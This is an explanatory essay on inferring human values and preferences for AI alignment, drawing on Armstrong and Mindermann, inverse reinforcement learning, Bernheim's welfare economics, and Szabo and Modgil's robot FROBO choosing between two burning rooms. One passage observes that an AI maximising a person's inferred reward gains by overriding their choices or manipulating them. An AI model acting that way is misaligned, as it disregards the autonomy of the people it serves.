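If the planner p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly perverse and always does the worst thing by its own standards. Suppose smoking is worth 1 to a smoker and abstaining is worth 0. A rational planner picks the option with the higher value and smokes. If smoking is instead worth −1, a perverse planner picks the option with the lower value and also smokes. The two smokers act identically in every situation, even though one likes cigarettes and the other dislikes them.

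Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, can't rule out the perverse smoker. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Getting from (p, R) to (−p, −R) takes only two changes of sign, so the shortest programs for the two pairs are nearly equal in length.

Simplicity even tends to favour bad explanations. Any program that produces a fitting pair needs only a short addition to produce π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. But a short program can turn π into a pair in which the reward is always zero and the planner just returns π. Another short program can turn π into a pair in which the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and the planner maximises immediate reward. These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest. A realistic explanation has to include the details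 of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are more complex than the empty ones. Their results also require a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair can be written as a single character.

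This ambiguity is worse than the usual one in inverse reinforcement learning. Observing someone in different environments can resolve the usual one if we assume a rule for how they choose, such as softmax. Without such an assumption, new environments don't help, because the perverse planner fits the behaviour there too.

People judge every day what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI could use such assumptions too, but someone would have to build them in.

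### Looking at how a person decides

Knowing how someone reached a choice can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money. Or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case her reward function is the exact negative of the first. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above one half. If she wants to flatter him, she calls because his confident manner leads her to put that chance below one half. Reading her algorithm would reveal her motive, provided that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents that.

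Armstrong's later research agenda relies on this kind of evidence. The AI would look for "partial preferences", which are comparisons a person makes in their mental model between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. It would find them by asking short hypothetical questions, or perhaps some day by examining the brain, and would then group, weight and add them. Armstrong acknowledges that calling these comparisons preferences is itself a normative assumption. Preferences about preferences still adjust the weights, but each can refer only to preferences below it, much as in the reader's proposal.

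In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies the agenda to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot also dislikes letting objects drift along a conveyor belt, but it prefers that only the bins matter. That preference is strong enough to reduce the weights of the conveyor-belt preferences to zero, which removes them from the final utility function.

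The robot's weights vary with the wording of the question, and the procedure averages them. An optional rule lowers the weight of any preference whose weight varied a lot. The procedure is sensible for a robot with sloppy training, but for a person whose priorities depend on the situation, it would average away the differences that a context-dependent value model is supposed to capture.

### Did the weights change, or did the person err?

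Suppose the smoker turns down a cigarette at home and accepts one in a bar. Smoking scores 1 for pleasure and 0 for health, and declining scores 0 for pleasure and 1 for health, so an additive model predicts that she smokes when pleasure has a weight above 0.5. At least three explanations are consistent with her two choices.

| Explanation | Weight on pleasure at home | Weight on pleasure in the bar | What would serve her |
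|---|---|---|---|
| Her priorities change | 0.3 | 0.6 | Smoking only in the bar |
| The bar clouds her judgment | 0.3 | 0.3 | Never smoking |
| Exaggerated fears at home put her off | 0.6 | 0.6 | Smoking in both places |

Watching her in more bars wouldn't help, since the planner in the second row can make the same mistake in all of them. An algorithm that fits separate weights to each context and allows only for random noise assumes the first row, so any systematic mistake would appear as a change in values. Correlated values can also make weights seem to change. Better-chosen comparisons can fix that, but they don't rule out a systematic mistake, because the person may make it in the new comparisons too.

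Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same reasoning to manipulation. When a person buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, one pair describes them as rational and now wanting the product, while another describes their wants as unchanged and their behaviour as controlled by the advertiser. The same two readings apply when a person's priorities shift after a conversation with a chatbot. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI "overrides" a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where they act very badly by that function's standards. This definition is clear, but applying it requires already knowing the reward function.

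In their framework, if a person isn't fully rational, an AI that maximises the person's reward function gains by taking over their choices. Classifying the cigarette in the bar as a mistake therefore gives the AI a reason to stop her from smoking it.

### How wrong can the assumptions be?

If we have to assume something about the planner, it matters whether a roughly correct assumption is good enough. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) for the three standard assumptions, which are that people choose optimally, follow the softmax rule, or behave as randomly as their goals allow. They work out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each assumption, and give conditions for how far real behaviour can depart from it before the inferences become faulty.

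Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very mild error in the assumed planner can cause a very large error in the inferred reward function.

Even a small error can mislead an analyst who compares contexts. The business traveller with a weight of 0.8 on efficiency takes the city route on 52% of trips under the Bradley–Terry model. If an app started listing the highway first, and this change alone lowered the figure to 49%, an analyst who ignored the order of the list would infer a weight of about 0.69 and conclude that the traveller now prefers the highway. If the app used that order only on Fridays, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the traveller cares less about efficiency on Fridays.

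*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to reduce such errors. Researchers can add known features of human decision-making to the model by hand, or try to learn the planner from data along with the reward. Learning the planner still requires a starting assumption. One attempt that Armstrong and Mindermann call promising begins with a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to systematic mistakes.

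### Bernheim: there may be no fixed weights to recover

The search for the right pair assumes that the person has a fixed reward function. The economist B. Douglas Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), doubts that people have anything like this. Someone can be worried about money, pleased about work and irritated by a mosquito bite without an overall sense of how well things are going. On his view, people combine these feelings into one judgment only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the weights they use may depend on what stands out at the time.

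If Bernheim is right, the smoker's weights of 0.3 at home and 0.6 in the bar can both be genuine, with no truer weight underlying them. On his account, people who choose consistently combine considerations in similar ways on different occasions, which doesn't require a stored ranking. Bernheim says this account seems truest to him, and he draws on psychologists' work on "constructed preferences". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise rejects the idea that preferences are the basis of alignment.

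Bernheim still needs a way to identify mistakes. Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, then infer the true preferences from the choices that aren't mistaken, which is circular. His own definition has two parts:

1. The person misunderstands the options or their consequences, given the information they have.
2. The person would choose a different available option in a setting where they didn't misunderstand.

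In his example, Norma picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers it containing bananas. The yellow box actually contains pears, and the red box contains apples, which she likes better than pears. Asking her what is in the boxes would expose the error. Regret alone would not, because "I wish I had picked the red box" might mean that her judgment has changed since, whereas "I forgot there were pears in this box" points to a failure of memory.

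Smoking is a harder case. In earlier work with Antonio Rangel, Bernheim drew on evidence that addictive substances disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, exaggerating the link between cue and reward. A cigarette accepted amid the sights and smells of a bar would then count as a mistake if the smoker would decline it without those cues. But Bernheim refuses to treat every choice of immediate pleasure over long-term plans as a mistake. Many cultures value living in the moment, and he wonders whether economists who always side with the long-term plan are just successful workaholics who think everyone else should be like them.

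### Evidence of a misunderstanding

The definition treats two similar-looking cases differently. In a study by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, people say how much they would pay for two kinds of investment. One offers $10 growing at 6% a day, compounded for 15 days. The other pays $24 after 15 days. These are the same apart from rounding, so a person who would pay different amounts for them is responding to the description. This doesn't prove a mistake, because the two descriptions might draw attention to different things the person cares about. But if the person also fails a test on compound interest, there are grounds to disregard the amount they would pay for the first investment and keep the amount they would pay for the second.

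The second case is a study of sales tax by Chetty, Looney and Kroft. Shoppers bought less when the price tags included the tax than when the shop added it at the till. The researchers treated the choices made when the tags left out the tax as mistakes. Bernheim objects that their own survey found shoppers knew about the tax. They may have forgotten it while choosing, or a tag that mentions tax may make people think about handing money to the government and weigh the purchase differently. The study doesn't rule out the second explanation, so in his view it hasn't shown that anyone made a mistake.

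Woodford (2017), in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science*, discusses a rule that would settle more cases. Under this rule, analysts rely on choices made in a "revelatory frame", Jacob Goldin's term for a setting that doesn't distort people's preferences. Price tags that include the tax are a natural candidate. But analysts must establish that one setting distorts preferences less than another, and if people construct their weights each time they choose, there may be no undistorted preference for any setting to reveal.

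### Living with an incomplete ranking

After removing the mistakes, Bernheim accepts whatever conflict remains. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. He proves that this is the only rule that meets three requirements: it produces no cycles, it agrees with choices that never vary, and it doesn't count as wrong any choice that has passed the test for mistakes.

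Suppose the traveller's app displays travel times prominently on some days and fuel use on others, and the traveller's weight on efficiency is 0.8 on the first kind of day and 0.4 on the second. The traveller understands both displays. The city route ranks first on the first kind of day and the highway on the second, so neither is better overall. But on every day both rank above the third route, a compromise that could not rank first under any weights. An assistant could safely drop the third route but would have to ask the traveller about the other two.

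Armstrong wants a reward function that an AI can act on, so his approach would produce a complete answer here. It requires a number of arbitrary choices, such as averaging over every order of the smoker's values, which was enough to decide whether she should smoke. Bernheim avoids these choices, but his rule may give no answer when an AI has to act. Suppose the smoker understands her options, would make a binding promise in the morning to give up cigarettes, and would still smoke in the evening. Bernheim's rule then doesn't favour either smoking or quitting, whereas Armstrong's model produces an answer by giving her rejection of smoking a weight.

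Armstrong and Bernheim disagree less about whether true weights exist. Armstrong says that his procedure constructs a utility function rather than discovering one. The theorem about planners and rewards still applies to Bernheim's approach, which excludes the perverse planner by assuming that people choose what they judge best for themselves. This assumption is sensible but normative, and no record of choices could establish it.

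Bernheim's rule also depends on separating what a person cares about from how the options are presented. A traveller's choices of different routes for business and leisure don't conflict if the purpose of the trip matters to them, but choices of different routes do conflict if only the display differs. In 2016, he recommended assuming that people don't care about the experience of choosing, because otherwise a policymaker can't infer from their choices what to choose for them.

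His later work casts doubt on that assumption. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) consider feelings that come from making a choice, such as guilt, pride and anxiety. In a laboratory experiment on redistributing money and in surveys about important economic decisions, they found that people's preferences depended on which options were available, so methods based only on choices mismeasured welfare. Ratings of happiness and satisfaction alone weren't enough either. A smoker might refuse a cigarette only because choosing it would make her feel guilty, and an assistant that learned from her refusal could wrongly conclude that she wouldn't have enjoyed it.

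## When weights differ between actions: how a unanimously preferred option can lose

The additive models described so far use the same weights for every option in a given situation. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, drop this restriction. In their main example, a firefighting robot must choose which of two rooms to enter, and the consequences are much easier to predict for one room than for the other. A moral theory that relies on predictions therefore gets less weight when the robot evaluates the less predictable room. Szabo and Modgil prove that such weights can lead the robot to choose the room that is worse according to every theory.

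### Moral theories in place of values

Their model comes from the study of moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when one isn't sure which moral theory is right. In the framework of MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), each theory t scores an action a by its "choiceworthiness" t(a), which represents the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Each theory also has a credence c(t) between 0 and 1, which expresses confidence in the theory. If the theories' scores are comparable, one should pick the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness, the sum of c(t)·t(a) over all the theories. This is the additive model, with theories in place of values and credences as weights.

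Szabo and Modgil mostly treat a credence as the share of a population that supports a theory. Researchers usually measure this support with simplified dilemmas, such as whether a self-driving car should swerve. These dilemmas leave out details that can make a theory a better or worse guide in a real case. Szabo and Modgil discuss limited time and computing power, uncertainty about distant consequences, situations that a rule's writers never anticipated, and extra options that turn a duty into a heroic sacrifice.

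### Adjusting the credences for each action

A contextual feature g(a, t) is a number above 0 and no higher than 1. A low number means that the context makes theory t a poor guide to action a. Szabo and Modgil give two ways to combine the features with the original credence:

- **Product:** c_a(t) = α · g₁(a, t) · … · gₘ(a, t) · c(t)
- **Minimum:** c_a(t) = α · min[g₁(a, t), …, gₘ(a, t), c(t)]

Here α rescales the credences so that they sum to 1 for each action. Szabo and Modgil call the minimum rule risk-averse because high numbers elsewhere can't make up for one low number. They don't claim that people do or should adjust their credences in either way.

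The robot FROBO is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade and has time to fight only one fire. The left room contains scarce insulin, and the right room contains an unconscious patient who will die without help. Utilitarianism, which recommends whatever does the most good, favours saving the insulin because FROBO's hurried calculation predicts that the blockade will last. A longer analysis would have shown that it will probably end soon. Deontology, which judges actions by rules, favours saving the patient because FROBO's one rule is to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger.

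The original credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. Szabo and Modgil set the feature for limited resources to 0.1 for utilitarianism's view of the left room and to 1 everywhere else. For the left room, the product rule gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for utilitarianism and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for deontology. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives credences of about 0.13 and 0.87. The minimum rule gives 0.2 and 0.8. For the right room, both rules leave the credences at 0.6 and 0.4.

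Utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while deontology scores them 0 and 3. With the product rule, the right room wins by 1.2 to 0.13. It would also win without the adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6. The adjustment would change the choice if deontology scored the right room 1 instead of 3. The left room would then lead by 0.6 to 0.4 before the adjustment and trail by 0.13 to 0.4 after it.

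The rescaling also increases the influence of any theory that the context does not affect. Suppose an extreme rule-based theory has a credence of 0.01 and a shortage of time cuts every other theory's feature to 0.1. Under the product rule, the extreme theory's credence rises to about 0.09. This could worsen fanaticism, a known problem in which a theory with very little support determines the decision because its scores are enormous. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), an earlier paper by Szabo, Modgil and two colleagues, looks for ways to avoid fanaticism using one credence per theory. Szabo and Modgil leave the effect of context on fanaticism for future work.

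### How the left room loses

Under the weak Pareto principle, if every theory scores one action above another, that action must also rank higher overall. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend a more demanding principle with the example of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so it would be a mistake to order the foie gras. Weak Pareto is even harder to reject, because it applies only when every theory scores one action strictly above the other.

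To show how the principle can fail, Szabo and Modgil replace deontology with two-level utilitarianism, under which an agent follows a moral rule where one applies and calculates consequences where none does. A rule about saving lives gives the right room a score of 3. No rule covers the left room, so its score of 4 comes from calculation. Under act utilitarianism, the other theory, both scores come from calculation, with 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. FROBO now has so little computing power that all calculations are unreliable, so the feature is 0.1 for every score except the rule-based one, where it is 1. The original credences are again 0.6 and 0.4, and the table uses the product rule.

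| Theory | Credence for left room | Score of left room | Credence for right room | Score of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room, but FROBO goes to the right one.

The product rule leaves the credences for the left room unchanged because the two features are both 0.1 and cancel when the rule rescales the credences. The theories therefore get the same credences as if both evaluations of that room were perfectly reliable, even though FROBO has no trustworthy evaluation of it. The minimum rule gives credences of 0.5 and 0.5 for the left room and 0.2 and 0.8 for the right. The left room then wins by 2.5 to 2.4, so FROBO enters a different room than it would under the product rule.

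The minimum rule can violate the principle with other numbers. Szabo and Modgil prove that a violation is possible for any method that meets two conditions. First, if one theory scores action a higher than some theory scores action b, there must be credences under which the method ranks a above b. Second, every possible set of credences must arise in some context.

The proof gives each action credences that produce the desired result. The right room scores 3 under two-level utilitarianism, while the left room scores only 1 under act utilitarianism. Putting nearly all the right room's credence on two-level utilitarianism and nearly all the left room's on act utilitarianism brings their totals close to 3 and 1. Under the product rule, each feature is set to the desired credence divided by the original one, times a constant small enough to keep every feature at or below 1. Rescaling then removes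 the constant. Under the minimum rule, each feature is set to the desired credence times the smallest original credence, so that the feature is always the lowest number.

The reversal needs overlapping scores. If every theory scored the left room above 3, no credences could give the right room a higher total.

### Is this Simpson's paradox?

Szabo and Modgil think the violation is acceptable because it is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the whole population. They cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men had a higher overall admission rate because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

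The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains the arithmetic with medical data. The success rate was higher with a treatment than without it for both men (61% versus 57%) and women (44% versus 40%). Yet the overall rate was 50% for both treated and untreated patients. This happened because women did worse with or without the treatment, and they made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones. If the two sexes stand for the two moral theories, and treatment and no treatment stand for the two rooms, the calculation has the same form as FROBO's, since each option's total is an average with its own weights.

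But the comparison doesn't support FROBO's choice. A doctor should give the treatment, because it helps both men and women and doesn't change anyone's sex. The overall rate, which corresponds to FROBO's weighted total, is misleading. Likewise, the university-wide rate at Berkeley was not a reliable way to tell whether any department discriminated against women.

Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, states that if a person prefers one act to another whether or not some event B occurs, they should also prefer it when they don't know whether B will occur, provided that the choice doesn't affect B's probability. An example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey shows why this condition matters. A businessman would be glad to own a certain property whichever candidate became mayor, but buying it before the election would help a candidate who he thinks would be a disaster for the city, so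 he can reasonably refuse. FROBO's choice of room meets the condition, because it doesn't change which moral theory is right or how many people support each one.

Szabo and Modgil could reply that an adjusted credence measures how much to trust a theory's score for a particular action, not how likely the theory is to be right. This reading fits their examples better. But it means the weighted total is not an expected value in the usual sense, so the arguments for maximising expected value don't automatically apply to it.

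### Shared weights and the zero point

With one set of credences for both rooms, the violation can't occur. The left room's lead is then

Σ c(t)·[t(left) − t(right)]

If every theory prefers the left room, every bracket is positive, and so is the sum. In the example, both brackets equal 1, so the left room wins by exactly 1 whatever the shared credences are. When the credences differ between rooms, the lead has a second part:

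Σ c_left(t)·[t(left) − t(right)] + Σ [c_left(t) − c_right(t)]·t(right)

The first sum is still 1. The second is about (0.4 − 0.87) × 3 = −1.41, so the left room loses by about 0.41. The second sum depends on how high the right room's scores are, as well as on the differences between the rooms.

The absolute level of a theory's scores is often arbitrary. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores gives the left room 1 and the right room 0. The theory still prefers the left room by the same margin, but the totals become 1 and 0, so the violation disappears. Subtracting any amount above about 0.87 has the same effect. If the credences were the same for both rooms, the subtraction would lower both totals equally and couldn't affect the choice.

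MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord distinguish two ways in which theories can be comparable. If theories are "unit-comparable", we can say that a difference on one theory is twice as large as a difference on another. If they are "level-comparable", we can also say that an action scores higher on one theory than a different action does on another. Maximising expected choiceworthiness with shared credences requires only unit-comparability, which is all they assume in their book. Action-specific credences require level-comparability as well. In their theorem, Szabo and Modgil compare one theory's score for the right room with another theory's score for the left.

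*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* notes that choiceworthiness traditionally has no privileged zero. One could set the zero at the value of doing nothing, but Szabo and Modgil's scores don't seem to do this, since act utilitarianism gives the right room 0 even though going there saves a life.

The adjustment can backfire if a theory's zero point is badly placed. In the original case, suppose deontology scored the left room 3 and the right room 6, instead of 0 and 3. Without the adjustment, the right room wins by 2.4 to 1.8. The product rule makes FROBO trust the utilitarian argument for saving the insulin less, so it moves credence for the left room from utilitarianism to deontology. Deontology's score is still higher for the right room, but its score for the left room is now higher than utilitarianism's. This raises the left room's total to 2.74 against 2.4 for the right room,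 and FROBO goes to save the insulin.

### What this means for learned grounding maps

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method recovers each grounding map only up to an added constant. This constant doesn't affect the choice when all options share the same weights, but it can decide the choice when weights differ between actions. One trained network might give the two rooms scores of 4 and 3 on some value, and another might give them 1 and 0. Both would fit the experts' graded comparisons perfectly, but the robot could choose a different room depending on which network it used. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't determine the constant. The experts would have to compare levels across values, for example by saying whether one room's safety is better than the other room's fairness, and it isn't clear what that comparison would mean.

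Weights that depend only on the situation, like ArmoRM's, prevent a unanimously preferred option from losing. If ArmoRM's gating network took the reply as input as well as the prompt, a reply could win despite scoring lower than another on all 19 objectives.

Action-specific weights can also enter a model unnoticed. For the driver who switches from efficiency to sustainability in densely populated areas, the weights may depend on the car's location, so a city route and a highway get different weights on the same trip. Suppose efficiency and sustainability have weights of 0.4 and 0.6 in the city, and 0.8 and 0.2 on the highway. The city route scores −2.0 on efficiency and −1.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −1.9 and −0.9. The city route wins by −1.40 to −1.70, although it is worse on both values. These scores already have a natural zero, no time and no fuel, so fixing the zero point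 doesn't always prevent the problem.

Often the analyst can represent the difference between actions in the grounding map instead of in the weights. Szabo and Modgil describe Sally, who is choosing between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. She cares less than usual about a good-value hotel because the weather will be lovely in both places and she will hardly be indoors. If rain were likely only in Malaga, an assistant could score each hotel by the benefit she would get from it in the hours she expects to spend there. It could then use the same weights for both destinations, instead of giving the hotel more weight for Malaga alone.

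### Should unreliable predictions change the weights or the beliefs?

FROBO's problem in the left room is a doubtful factual prediction, and expected value can already account for doubt about facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord set such doubt aside only to keep their examples simple. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* mentions that each theory's scores can take factual doubt into account.

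Suppose the blockade will last with probability p. If it lasts, both forms of utilitarianism prefer the left room by 1, as before. If it ends soon, the hospital can replace the insulin, so suppose both prefer the right room by 1. The left room's expected lead is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on both theories. If p is 0.3, both prefer the right room by 0.4, and FROBO goes right under any shared credences. If p is 0.8, it goes left. The zero points make no difference in either case.

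This approach also explains the suspicion that agreement between the theories shouldn't count for much here. Both rank the left room higher because of the same unreliable forecast, so they can both be wrong for the same reason. Correcting the forecast corrects both scores, but changing the credences doesn't change the scores of 1 and 4.

A robot without time to analyse the blockade or work out p could instead estimate p from a record of how often its quick forecasts had turned out to be right. The feature value of 0.1 also needs a basis, and a record of forecasts is more direct evidence for p than for a theory's credence.

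Some of Szabo and Modgil's other examples don't involve a mistaken forecast. A rule against vehicles in a park shouldn't keep out an ambulance, so Szabo and Modgil would lower the credence of a theory that applies the rule literally. One could instead correct the theory's score by adding the exception that the rule's drafters would have wanted. In another example, a self-driving car in a tunnel seems able to spare three pedestrians only by killing its passenger. If it turns out that the car can also slide along the wall and risk lesser injuries, the sacrifice may no longer be a duty. As with the dinner guest's politeness, the score depends on which other options are available, so this change also belongs in the grounding map.

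If nobody can say how to correct the scores, FROBO could lower utilitarianism's credence for the whole situation. In the example where the left room lost, using 0.13 and 0.87 for both rooms gives the left room 3.61 and the right room 2.61, so the unanimously preferred left room wins. But FROBO then also discounts predictions it can make reliably. In the original case, Szabo and Modgil adjust each room separately because even a hurried robot can tell that going to the right room will save the patient.
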